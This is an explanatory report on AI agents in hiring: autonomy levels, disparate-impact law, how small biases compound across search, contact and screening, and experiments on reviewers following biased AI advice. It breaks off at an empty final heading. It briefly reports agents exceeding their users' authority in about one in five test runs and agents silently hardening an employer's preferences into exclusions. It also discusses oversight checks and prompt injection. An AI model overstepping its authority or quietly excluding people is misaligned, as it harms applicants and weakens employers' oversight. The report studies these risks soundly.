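# Delegating judgement to AI agents and detecting systematic bias in consequential decisions

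## What it means to let an AI agent decide about people

An AI agent is a language model with tools, such as web search, e-mail or access to a database, that let it act towards a goal as well as answer questions. Employers have begun to use agents for parts of the work of choosing people. Older software scores each applicant's CV, and the recruiter decides whom to call. An agent told to fill a post looks for candidates, reads what it finds, decides whom to contact and whom to leave out, and gives the recruiter a few names.

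Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, describe a change in what recruiting software produces. Early systems matched one person with one job, later ones ranked lists, and the newest handle a whole case from the request to the shortlist. They reserve the term "recruiting agent" for a system that keeps track of a case, gathers information through tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. The choices it makes along the way, such as whom to look up or what to ask, are intermediate decisions. The outcome for the applicant is a consequential decision, meaning one that affects a person's access to work, credit, housing, care, education or public benefits.

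Some form of AI is already common in this work. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites surveys of US human resources professionals in which the share of organisations using AI for personnel tasks was 26% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. An earlier survey found that hiring was the most common use. In a 2023 survey, most Americans opposed letting AI make the final hiring decision, and roughly two in three said they would rather not apply for a job if AI helped decide who was hired.

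### Delegation

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) distinguishes using AI from delegating to it, which is a strong form of reliance. It defines delegation as adopting an AI-generated recommendation, interpretation or framing in a consequential decision with limited independent verification, limited comparison with alternatives, or reduced deliberation. Any one of these last three conditions is enough. Asking a model for background information need not count as delegation, but accepting its answer as the basis for action may.

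For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters in late 2025 about their use of generative AI. Nearly all felt that they alone controlled their hiring decisions. Yet in their accounts, AI systems drafted the job descriptions, interview questions and scoring rubrics, and summarised what candidates had said. Because this definition of delegation includes framing, a recruiter who personally chooses whom to hire, but by criteria that a model wrote and nobody examined, counts as having delegated part of the decision.

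Nobody knows yet how common delegation in this strong sense is. Research on automation doesn't settle the question, since people sometimes over-rely on machines and sometimes abandon them after seeing one error. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, who are mainly concerned with people consulting chatbots about health, law or money, caution that most existing studies measure intentions, willingness, adoption or self-reported use, and that few observe what people do with the advice when the decision has real consequences. As firmer tests, they propose measuring how often people follow an AI recommendation that contradicts their own prior view or an expert's, and whether people search less and spend less time weighing the options once they have the recommendation.

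The figures above also fall short of that standard. A count of organisations that use AI doesn't measure how closely anyone checks it, and the 22 interviews record what people remember of their own habits. With agents, though, whether anyone checks depends partly on how the system is designed. If an employer sets up an agent to reject applicants before any person sees them, nobody has verified those rejections, however careful the staff may be.

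### What the user keeps at each level of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a scale for this design choice. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper treats autonomy as separate from capability, because designers can require a very capable agent to ask before every step or let a weak one run unattended. Its five levels are named after the user's role in each. The paper illustrates them with an agent that writes an economics report, and the last column of the table below applies them to filling a job vacancy.

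| Level | User's role | What the user keeps | Filling a post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The plan and every judgement of preference; the agent acts only on request or after approval | The recruiter reads the applications and asks the agent to summarise one |
| 2 | Collaborator | A share of the work, and the power to edit the agent's part or take it over at any time | Recruiter and agent split the pile; the recruiter can reopen any file |
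| 3 | Consultant | A say when the agent asks, and the right to request changes, but no direct takeover | The agent searches and ranks, and asks whether experience matters more than location |
| 4 | Approver | A yes or no on consequential actions, and help when the agent gets stuck | The agent prepares a shortlist and invitations; the recruiter confirms them |
| 5 | Observer | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch | The agent fills the post |

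An agent can decide about people below level 5, even though on paper a person still signs off on what matters up to level 4. Suppose 300 people apply for a job and the agent shortlists six for the recruiter. The agent's role is roughly advisory for those six, whom the recruiter still has to approve, but it has already rejected the other 294. This can happen from level 3 upwards, where the agent plans and carries out most of the task, and even at level 2 if the recruiter never looks at the agent's half of the applications.

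Approval rules also catch some choices better than others. Feng and colleagues note that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. A rule can hold back an invitation because sending one is an action, but leaving somebody out of a search may involve no outward action for the rule to stop.

They recommend level 1 for high-stakes work that demands expertise, and level 4 for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. This advice is hard to apply to hiring, because screening applications fits both descriptions. Each rejection is a small choice among hundreds for the recruiter, but it means the applicant doesn't get the job.

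Zhao and Wei also distinguish between what a system may do in the workflow and what it may decide about employment. They define four levels of workflow permission: observing, recommending, preparing an action for approval, and executing it. A system at the highest level may write to candidates or interview them on its own while a person keeps the final say over the hire. None of the 40 works they coded establishes that an automated system can safely be given final hiring authority, though they do not present these works as a census of the field. The law has separate tests for what counts as a decision.

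### Why organisations delegate

The first reasons for delegating are cost and speed. The recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed described pressure to be more productive, company targets for using AI, and a flood of applications that candidates now produce with AI. One said an internal screening tool acted as a filter that kept her from wasting time, and that she did not necessarily have to double-check whom it removed. Yet the participants reported only marginal gains in efficiency.

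Of the reasons to delegate, consistency has the best experimental support. In a field experiment described in Chicago Booth's *AI on the Job*, researchers randomly assigned over 70,000 applicants for jobs in healthcare, IT and industry to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) reports that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer. More of them started work and stayed, and the people hired were no less productive. The transcripts suggest that this was because the AI interviews were more structured, varied less between applicants, and drew out more job-relevant information.

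The result is strong evidence for delegating the interview but much weaker evidence for delegating the decision, because a human recruiter made the final choice in every case. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, applicants could book an interview sooner, but recruiters took about twice as long to review notes from the AI's interviews as notes from human-led ones.

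Researchers have also documented discrimination by people at several stages of hiring, from the first look at a CV to judgements of "culture fit". Some of the recruiters hoped AI would reduce it, and one director of recruitment wanted to get "past the biases of my recruiters". Surati and colleagues saw a risk that AI could instead make it worse, because recruiters who no longer trusted polished, AI-written applications were falling back on gut feeling and culture fit, where human bias is a known problem.

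The fair comparison for an agent is with the people who would otherwise decide, and they are far from neutral. But consistency does not help with every kind of error. If interviewers vary at random, some applicants are lucky and others are not, and a more uniform process reduces the role of luck. If an agent is biased against a group, however, perfect consistency means that it applies the bias to every member of that group.

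### Bias, unfairness and two kinds of discrimination

In measurement, "bias" means a systematic shift in decisions linked to a group or attribute. An agent is biased in this sense if it scores women's CVs half a point lower on average than equivalent CVs from men. Random variation, such as giving the same CV a 7 today and a 6 tomorrow, is noise. Measurement alone cannot settle whether a shift is unfair. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) gives the example of an employer who requires stockroom workers to be at least six feet tall. Counting is enough to show that the rule excludes far more women than men, but judging whether it is unjustified requires knowing how high the shelves are and whether a step stool would do. A procedure can also be unsound without showing any shift, as when an agent chooses a nurse by drawing names at random.

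US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, and the distinction is useful well beyond the courts. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait, such as race, sex, age or disability. An agent that marks an application down because the name suggests a Black applicant would be doing this, although the legal definition refers to intentional harm, which is hard to apply to a language model. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking rule burdens one group more than another without adequate justification. An agent that rejects everyone with a two-year gap in their CV never considers sex, but if more women than men have taken such breaks to raise children, the rule burdens women more.

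The second idea entered US employment law in 1971, when the Supreme Court held in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* that the company could not require a high school diploma or a general intelligence test that disproportionately excluded Black applicants and had no significant relation to doing the job. Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, in 1991. A statistical disparity alone never establishes liability. The plaintiff must identify a specific practice and show that it causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer as well.

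### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

Auditors looking for a disparity usually begin with the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. If 400 men and 300 women apply for a set of posts and the agent invites 80 men and 45 women, the selection rates are 20% and 15%, and the impact ratio for women is 15/20, or 0.75.

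Under the US four-fifths rule of thumb (Code of Federal Regulations, 2010), federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but not a higher one. The women in the example fall below this threshold, and three more invitations would have brought them exactly to it (48 of 300 is 16%, and 16/20 is 0.8). The rule is a fairly coarse screening device, because the ratio also depends on how selective the process is. At rates of 60% and 55%, the same gap of five percentage points gives a ratio of 0.92, which passes.

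The rule's official standing is in doubt. It belongs to the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. One of them, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), explained how to assess adverse impact in AI selection tools in *Title VII and AI* (2023), but the Congressional Research Service noted that agencies had taken guidance of this kind off their websites by July 2025. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which acknowledges that the Guidelines are still in effect but calls them unconstitutional on the ground that they pressure employers into race-based decisions to avoid liability. On its reading, disparate impact counts only where it points to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The EEOC has since moved to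 withdraw the Guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review, and the law firm Ogletree reports that final action is officially scheduled for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027.

Title VII remains in force, and private plaintiffs can still sue under it. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional*, an article from the human resources association SHRM, quotes a lawyer who calls the opinion a shift in the government's position, not a change in the law itself. An impact ratio of 0.75 describes the same gap whether or not an agency treats it as evidence. Plaintiffs must still name the specific practice that causes the gap. A height requirement is easy to name, but when an agent has produced its shortlist through hundreds of unreviewed judgements, it is much harder to say which of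 them was the practice.

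## How a delegated goal becomes a chain of decisions

Suppose an employer tells an agent to find "an experienced payroll manager, ideally local". No database has a field for that, so the agent has to decide what counts as experienced, how near is local, where to look and which of the people it finds to message. Each decision rules out some candidates, and most of these decisions leave little record.

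Zhao and Wei write the process as a chain, $q \to \hat{q} \to R_K \to F \to L$. The request $q$ becomes a structured list of requirements $\hat{q}$. A search with those requirements returns a pool $R_K$ of at most $K$ people, filters such as the right to work in the country cut the pool to $F$, and a ranking turns $F$ into the shortlist $L$. The system then weighs the evidence on each requirement and decides what to do only for the people in $L$. Early errors limit what later steps can achieve, since even a perfect ranking cannot recover a qualified person whom the search never returned.

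### From a vague goal to six names

The table uses invented details to show the steps of the payroll search. In this example, the software logs every search, message and status change, but does not require the agent to record the options it did not choose.

| Step | Judgement the agent makes | What the log holds | What the recruiter sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set criteria | "Experienced" means five unbroken years; "local" means within 20 miles | The final criteria, without the alternatives | The criteria, if the agent shows them |
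| Choose where to search | Two professional networks and three job titles will do | Search terms and the profiles they returned | "240 results" |
| Decide whom to contact | 60 profiles look worth a message | The 60 messages | A count of messages |
| Ask for more information | Some unclear CVs merit a question | Questions and replies, but nothing for the CVs it did not query | Fuller profiles for the people it asked |
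| Drop people | No mention of a certificate means no certificate | A change of status, perhaps with a one-line reason | Nothing |
| Rank the rest | Payroll software counts for more than team size | Scores | An order |
| Present a shortlist | Six names are enough, and these are their strengths | The document itself | Six names with a summary of each |

In the first row, the employer said "ideally", but the agent treated the preference as a rule. Zhao and Wei say the typical failure at the start of the chain is that an agent silently turns a preference into a hard exclusion. The agent's two rules can also act as proxies for ethnicity and sex, because neighbourhoods differ in ethnic make-up and career breaks are more common among women. Some sourcing agents ask the employer clarifying questions before they search, which makes the choice visible but doesn't show that the resulting criteria are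 lawful or relevant to the job.

Later in the chain, missing information becomes a problem. A CV that does not mention a certificate is not evidence that the applicant lacks one, so Zhao and Wei recommend that a system mark each requirement as supported, contradicted or unknown. Otherwise an agent may ask one applicant for the certificate and reject another for not listing it, and no log entry will compare the two cases.

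Human decisions also leave gaps in the record. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service, from 2017 to 2022. Human analysts searched a commercial platform called TalentClue and drew up shortlists for employers. The agency did not record which keywords they used, whom the searches left out, or why an analyst picked one person over another. The platform offered sex and age as search filters, and nobody recorded whether the analysts used them. An agent could improve on this because software can easily log every query, but the queries alone would not explain why it chose one candidate over another.

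The result depends on how the steps are arranged as well as on which model carries them out. *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (Gao and Jiang, 2026) compared two ways of screening the same 600 constructed pairs of CV and job posting. In the first, a language model scored each pair in a single call. In the second, an agent that saw only the CV answered questions from an agent that saw only the posting, for up to twelve rounds, and fixed rules turned the agents' scores into a pass or a fail. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the two agents passed 39.3% of pairs and the single call passed 33.3%. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 35.5% and 34.0%.

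These totals understate the change. Gao and Jiang lowered the single-call threshold on the borderline cases until both procedures passed similar numbers. GPT-5.5 then consistently passed 43 applications by the single call and 36 by the exchange, but only 24 applications were in both groups. The study can't show which procedure chose better, and it isn't evidence for or against bias because it did not control signals of group membership in the CVs. It does show that an employer can change which applicants reach a human reader by switching procedures, even with the same model and a similar pass rate.

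The exchange also began with a simple rule, which rejected any pair where the CV listed fewer than 10% of the required skills by name. It stopped 203 of the 600 pairs before any model ran. Nearly all of these were deliberately poor matches, but nine were borderline. The agents never discussed them, so Gao and Jiang had no record to show how they would have fared.

### How small gaps multiply

A simpler example is a chain with three steps. Over a year, 8,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, could fill an employer's vacancies. Each step passes 50% of the people from group A who reach it and 45% of those from group B.

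| After this step | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio of the step | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 4,000 | 3,600 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Contact | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Screening | 1,000 | 729 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

Each step satisfies the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.9, but the whole chain fails it, passing 12.5% of group A and 9.1% of group B. The ratios multiply (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729), so an employer who checks each tool separately can find nothing wrong with any of them. To keep the overall ratio at 0.8, a three-step chain needs a ratio of about 0.93 at each step. Longer chains need higher ratios, such as about 0.97 for each of the seven steps in the payroll search.

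A recruiter who treats both groups equally at the end cannot undo this disparity. If she picks one in ten people from each group on the shortlists, she takes 100 from group A and 73 from group B, so the ratio is still 0.73. To restore parity, she would have to pick from group B at 1.37 times the rate for group A. She would then be treating people differently because of their group, and her own step would fail the four-fifths rule because group A's selection rate would be 73% of group B's.

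Multiplying the pass rates gives the exact overall rate as long as each rate counts only the people who reached that step. But real steps may not all favour the same group, and a repeated filter may have no further effect. After the agent has excluded everyone with a career break, for example, a second check for breaks removes nobody. The gap between groups can also shrink. If an early step holds group B to a stricter standard, the members who pass will tend to be stronger, so a later step that judges merit accurately will pass a larger share of them. Bias is more likely to compound when several steps rely on different proxies for the same group, or when one slightly biased model makes a new judgement at each step.

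In the Barcelona records, some gaps between groups of candidates grew from one step to the next and others shrank. Analysts shortlisted 10.27% of Spanish candidates and 5.80% of those from other EU countries, a ratio of 0.565. They forwarded 0.518% and 0.200% of these groups to employers, a ratio of 0.386. If everyone they forwarded came from a shortlist, the forwarding step alone had a ratio of about 0.68, which compounded the gap from shortlisting. Galdón-Clavell treats the finding as indicative only, because 14.5% of records lack a country of origin and the data contain nothing on language skills or the recognition of foreign qualifications. Age groups, by contrast, differed more at shortlisting than in final hiring. The ratio at one step is therefore not enough to predict whether a gap will grow or shrink later in the chain.

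Employers may struggle even to make this calculation. Commercial hiring tools range from software that writes job descriptions to software that predicts who will stay, and employers often combine products from several vendors. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) points out that this makes the source of a bias hard to isolate. A vendor that supplies only the screening tool can truthfully report a ratio of 0.9 for that tool.

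### How closely people watch agents work

Somebody might still catch the problem while the agent is working. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) gives some idea of how closely people supervise agents. It draws on complete sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and on 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models.

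People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any action in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching for moments when they need to step in, and on this view good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters.

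That is plausible for programming, where a failed test makes an error visible, but much less convincing for hiring. A recruiter can step in when the agent drafts a clumsy message, but can't tell from a page of 240 search results whether the search missed half the qualified women.

Agents also stop on their own. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and in 35% of its stops it offered the user a choice between approaches. An agent that asked whether "local" was a requirement would hand the first step of the payroll search back to the employer. But it is uncertain how much the employer would really decide. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 86% of the time, professional analysts took the option that the researchers had randomly set the agent to favour.

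For the customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have some human involvement and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because the model used to classify the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when Anthropic's manual check found none. The share was also lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%), and filling a vacancy is not a simple task.

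There is even more reason to be cautious about the 0.8% figure. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an e-mail to a customer. A database entry marking an applicant "not selected" is easy to reverse, but reversing it doesn't help the applicant once somebody else has the job. The harm in the three-step example also comes entirely from how the actions combine, and Anthropic says that it "cannot reconstruct how individual actions compose into longer sequences" because it analysed calls one at a time.

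The data come from a single provider and cover late 2025 and early 2026. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls, and no other field accounts for more than a few per cent. The analysis includes finance as one of the smaller fields, but it does not give separate rates of human involvement for lending, insurance, public benefits or recruitment.

Since February, Anthropic has moved its products further away from asking users to approve each action. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission, and that people who click "approve" so often stop paying close attention. In August, the company made the default on most plans an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in an October update that most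 of its other apps would follow. The February rates of auto-approval therefore describe the product before its default changed.

In Anthropic's tests, the check caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. But those were dangers to computer security, and choosing a 20-mile search radius is not one of them. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the blogger Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu, whose examples of the main risks were prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material an agent reads) and data theft.

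Evidence on agents that choose among people is thinner. Zhao and Wei cite the annual report of Tongdao Liepin, a Chinese recruiting company, which describes agents that work out an employer's requirements, find candidates, communicate with them and support interviews. The report shows that such products exist, but not how closely anybody checks them. The system carried out actions itself in only two of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) says the main use of language models in commercial hiring is matching jobs to candidate profiles before any human contact, but the works it cites for this date from 2019 and 2020, before today's language models existed. At least one company, the job site Indeed, has paused a feature that automatically submitted applications for job seekers and kept the version in which they review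 a draft first.

### Setting the boundary in advance

If nobody will approve every step, an employer can decide beforehand what the agent may do alone. Three frameworks from 2026 set out how to write down these limits. They are general rather than specific to hiring, but the three-step chain is a fair test of them.

*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) first requires a team to justify using an agent at all. Among other things, the team must explain why nobody can fix the steps in advance, how it will limit harm, and by what margin the agent should beat a simpler system. If the justification is sound, the team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy that covers the agent's purpose, its authority, the information it may use and remember, when it must hand over to a person, and how the team will monitor it and manage later changes. The policy separates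 actions the agent may take alone from those it may only propose and those it may never take. In the paper's main example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges may read charts and compare medication lists alone, may draft instructions for a clinician to approve, and may never sign the discharge order.

A policy of this kind for the payroll search would probably let the agent search and read profiles without approval, since read-only actions are the standard case for the top tier. It would require approval for invitations and prohibit job offers. It would not catch the compounding, because the tiers apply to one action at a time and contain no rule about rates across groups. An employer could add such a rule, since the policy has sections for success criteria and monitoring. The hospital team already commits to measuring its agent's benefit over 90 patient episodes. An employer who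 added "the impact ratio from search to shortlist, over all of this year's vacancies" would find the ratio of 0.73, but the template has no prompt for this measure.

Nobody has yet tested the policy on a working system, and writing a limit down does not ensure that an agent keeps to it. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a study by Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon universities in which 19.2% of test runs involved agents exceeding the authority their users had given them.

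Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an organisation authorises in advance:

$$D = \{a \in A : \sigma(a) \wedge \epsilon(a) \wedge \pi(a) \wedge \iota(a)\}$$

Here $A$ is everything the agent could do. An action $a$ is inside the envelope only if it fits the task ($\sigma$), uses permitted evidence ($\epsilon$), follows a permitted procedure ($\pi$) and lies within the agent's authority ($\iota$). For example, an agent that rebooks business travel might be allowed to hold a new fare without asking only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the extra cost is below a cap. Since an agent often can't be sure that all four conditions hold, a second version of the definition requires a higher probability that they hold when the action is more serious.

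Armesto and Kolb's framework also covers sequences of actions. It authorises a sequence only if every step is inside its envelope and the whole sequence satisfies a further constraint, $G$, which can cover the order of steps, the separation of duties and cumulative risk. For example, a company may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but not do both in one workflow. Of the three frameworks, this one comes closest to detecting the compounding. An employer could define $G$ so that the agent must stop if the overall impact ratio falls below 0.8.

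In practice the constraint would have to cover many vacancies. If a single search starts with 16 people from each group, the three steps leave on average two from group A and about one and a half from group B, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The employer must also decide what happens when the constraint fails. An agent that repaired the ratio by adding members of group B would be selecting by group, and the US Justice Department objects to this kind of pressure in the Uniform Guidelines. Pausing and sending the agent's criteria and filters to a person would be safer. The framework is purely conceptual and leaves such choices open, and Armesto and Kolb stress that a harmful policy can still authorise a harmful action.

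*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examines longer chains, in which agents pass work on to other agents. Its main safeguard is "contract-first decomposition". Whoever delegates a task must be able to verify the result precisely. If the result is too subjective or would take too many resources to check, they must split the task into smaller pieces until each has a workable check. This makes sense for computer code, but it could backfire in the three-step chain, because dividing the work of producing a shortlist into search, contact and screening creates three pieces that each pass at 0.9.

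Their arrangement for reporting along a chain has a similar weakness. An agent in the middle signs a summary of its subcontractor's work, which might include a quality score, and the original delegator relies on that summary. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that long chains can carry small errors a long way. They borrow from organisational theory the idea of a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without critical thought, and want agents to question requests that are technically safe but ambiguous in context. However, an agent that received "search within 20 miles" from another agent would first have to recognise that the instruction needed questioning. They also want organisations to verify the combined effect of many separate permissions on what agents may access. The example needs the same check on who gets through.

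For hiring, Zhao and Wei propose a fuller hand-over to the recruiter. Besides the shortlist, the recruiter would see the pool that the search returned, the filters, the source for each claim about a candidate and whatever remains uncertain before approving anything. The system would store all this with the recruiter's decision and reasons. Zhao and Wei say the design still needs testing. A recruiter could not detect a ratio of 0.73 from one such file, but anyone who added up a year's files could calculate the ratio from the search results onwards, provided the employer also knew each person's group.

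## Why a human reviewer often misses the bias

The usual safeguard against a biased agent is a person who checks its work. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. But review helps only if the reviewer overrules the agent in the right cases. She may well not, both because people misjudge how far to trust a machine and because a single application seldom shows that anything is wrong.

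### Trusting a machine too much or too little

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A recruiter makes the first kind of error by inviting a weak candidate whom the agent praised, and the second by never looking for a strong candidate whom the agent left out. Errors of omission are probably the bigger worry with agents, because most of their judgements about people leave someone off a list.

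*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that covered aviation, medicine and the military. The review attributed over-reliance to how people divide their attention. On this account, a recruiter with forty open vacancies checks the agent less because her attention is on other work, even if she knows the agent can be wrong. Language models may make over-reliance worse because their advice comes with a fluent explanation that makes it more credible.

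The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported in 2015 that people wrongly avoid algorithms after seeing them err. An averse reviewer overrules the agent more often, but she will also reject good advice, and her corrections reduce a bias only if they change decisions about the applicants it harmed.

### A bias that no single file shows

Those applicants are hard to find. In the earlier example, an agent invited 80 of 400 men and 45 of 300 women to interview. At the men's rate of 20%, it would have invited 60 women, so 15 women lost an interview. If a conscientious recruiter reads the files of all 255 rejected women, 240 of those files belong to women who would have been rejected even without the gap, and nothing distinguishes the other 15. Every file contains some plausible reason for rejection, such as fewer years of experience or a missing certificate.

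It may not even make sense to ask which 15 they were. If the agent scored every woman slightly lower, it reduced each woman's chances a little, and the rejections near the cut-off would all look like close decisions that happened to go against the candidate. Reading only the shortlist helps even less, because all 125 people on it may deserve their interviews.

As in the payroll search, the bias appears only as a difference in rates across many files. The agent's written reasons would reveal it only if they mentioned the factor that drove the decision, and models' explanations sometimes omit that factor.

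### How closely people followed biased advice

Wilson and colleagues tested what reviewers do with biased advice. They asked 528 people recruited online in the United States to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Eight were well paid, such as nurse practitioner and computer systems analyst, and eight were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to pick three of five men for interview. Two of the men were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the comparison. Other raters had judged these four men's CVs to be similar in quality. The fifth man was plainly unqualified. Names and memberships of student or cultural associations signalled race. Participants who rejected the unqualified man had to choose either two white men and one non-white man, or one white man and two non-white men.

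Participants first chose candidates without AI advice. In three further scenarios, shown in random order, they saw recommendations that the researchers had set in advance. Neutral advice recommended one white and one non-white candidate. Severely biased advice recommended two candidates from the same group. Moderately biased advice favoured one group at rates taken from tests of three real language models. The bias favoured white candidates in some scenarios and non-white candidates in others. The researchers excluded some scenarios, partly because of an error in the advice shown to early participants, which left 1,526.

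The table shows how often the advice favoured white candidates, and the estimated probability that participants then chose a white majority.

| Advice | Well-paid jobs: advice | Well-paid jobs: people | Poorly paid jobs: advice | Poorly paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
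| Moderate bias towards non-white candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias towards non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

Without advice, people's choices were close to even, and neutral advice made no significant difference. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices did not differ significantly from it. However, one of the four shifts under moderate bias, towards non-white candidates for the poorly paid jobs, was not significantly different from choices made without advice. When the advice was severely biased, people followed it slightly less closely but still chose the favoured group in roughly 85% to 91% of scenarios.

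Each participant saw moderate bias once and severe bias once, which was too little to work out a rate. They were in much the same position as a recruiter reviewing a single file.

Participants who distrusted the AI's advice were still sometimes swayed by it. Those who rated the recommendations as poor were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates for well-paid jobs when severely biased advice favoured non-white candidates. Among those who called the advice unimportant, severe bias that matched common racial stereotypes changed decisions by only 4% on average, but severe bias in the opposite direction changed them by 49.3%. Perhaps people are better at resisting a prejudice they recognise, though these analyses were exploratory. Neither hiring experience nor familiarity with AI in hiring helped to predict participants' choices.

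Some participants took an implicit association test before screening and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories, in this case race and social status, and many employers use such tests in training. The University of Washington announced that bias dropped 13% when participants began with the test, but the evidence in the paper is weaker. The order of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on how differently people treated well-paid and poorly paid jobs. The 13% describes a trend in some of the pairwise comparisons, such as a 13.0% increase in preference for Black candidates for well-paid jobs, but none of the pairwise comparisons was significant. The significant result also combines scenarios with and without AI advice, so it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow a biased AI.

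The set-up limits how far the main result applies to real hiring. Simulated advice let the researchers control the bias exactly, but participants had no history with the system and no chance to question it. Most were not recruiters, and they had no stake in whether the people they picked could do the job. All the serious candidates were also about equally good, so following the advice did not lower the quality of the choice and was a convenient way to break a tie. People might resist the advice more when one candidate is clearly better. Still, the experiment is a reasonable model of the many real shortlisting decisions that are close calls made in about a minute per CV.

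### Professionals who resisted the advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with more realistic reviewers and incentives. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, either to hire or to lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers under a time limit or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

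One group decided alone. Another received grades from a "fair" AI that did not use gender or nationality. The last group received grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not change how much weight people gave the advice. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, people chose the favoured applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following its advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion and say they did not observe automation bias.

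The biased advice still changed the outcome. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair AI and reversed with the generic AI, putting women at a disadvantage. The generic AI also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about as strongly with an AI as without one.

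This seems to conflict with the result of Wilson and colleagues, whose participants followed the advice almost completely. The applicants in the European study differed in ways that the professionals could see and cared about, which gave the professionals more reason to disagree with the advice. But in both experiments, biased advice moved decisions in the direction it favored, and even a small effect is enough to matter. Suppose an AI always prefers the man when comparing a man and a woman, and a reviewer takes its advice 55% of the time. She selects 55% of the men and 45% of the women, an impact ratio of 0.82, even though she overrules the AI in almost half of the cases.

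### The same reviewers with different models

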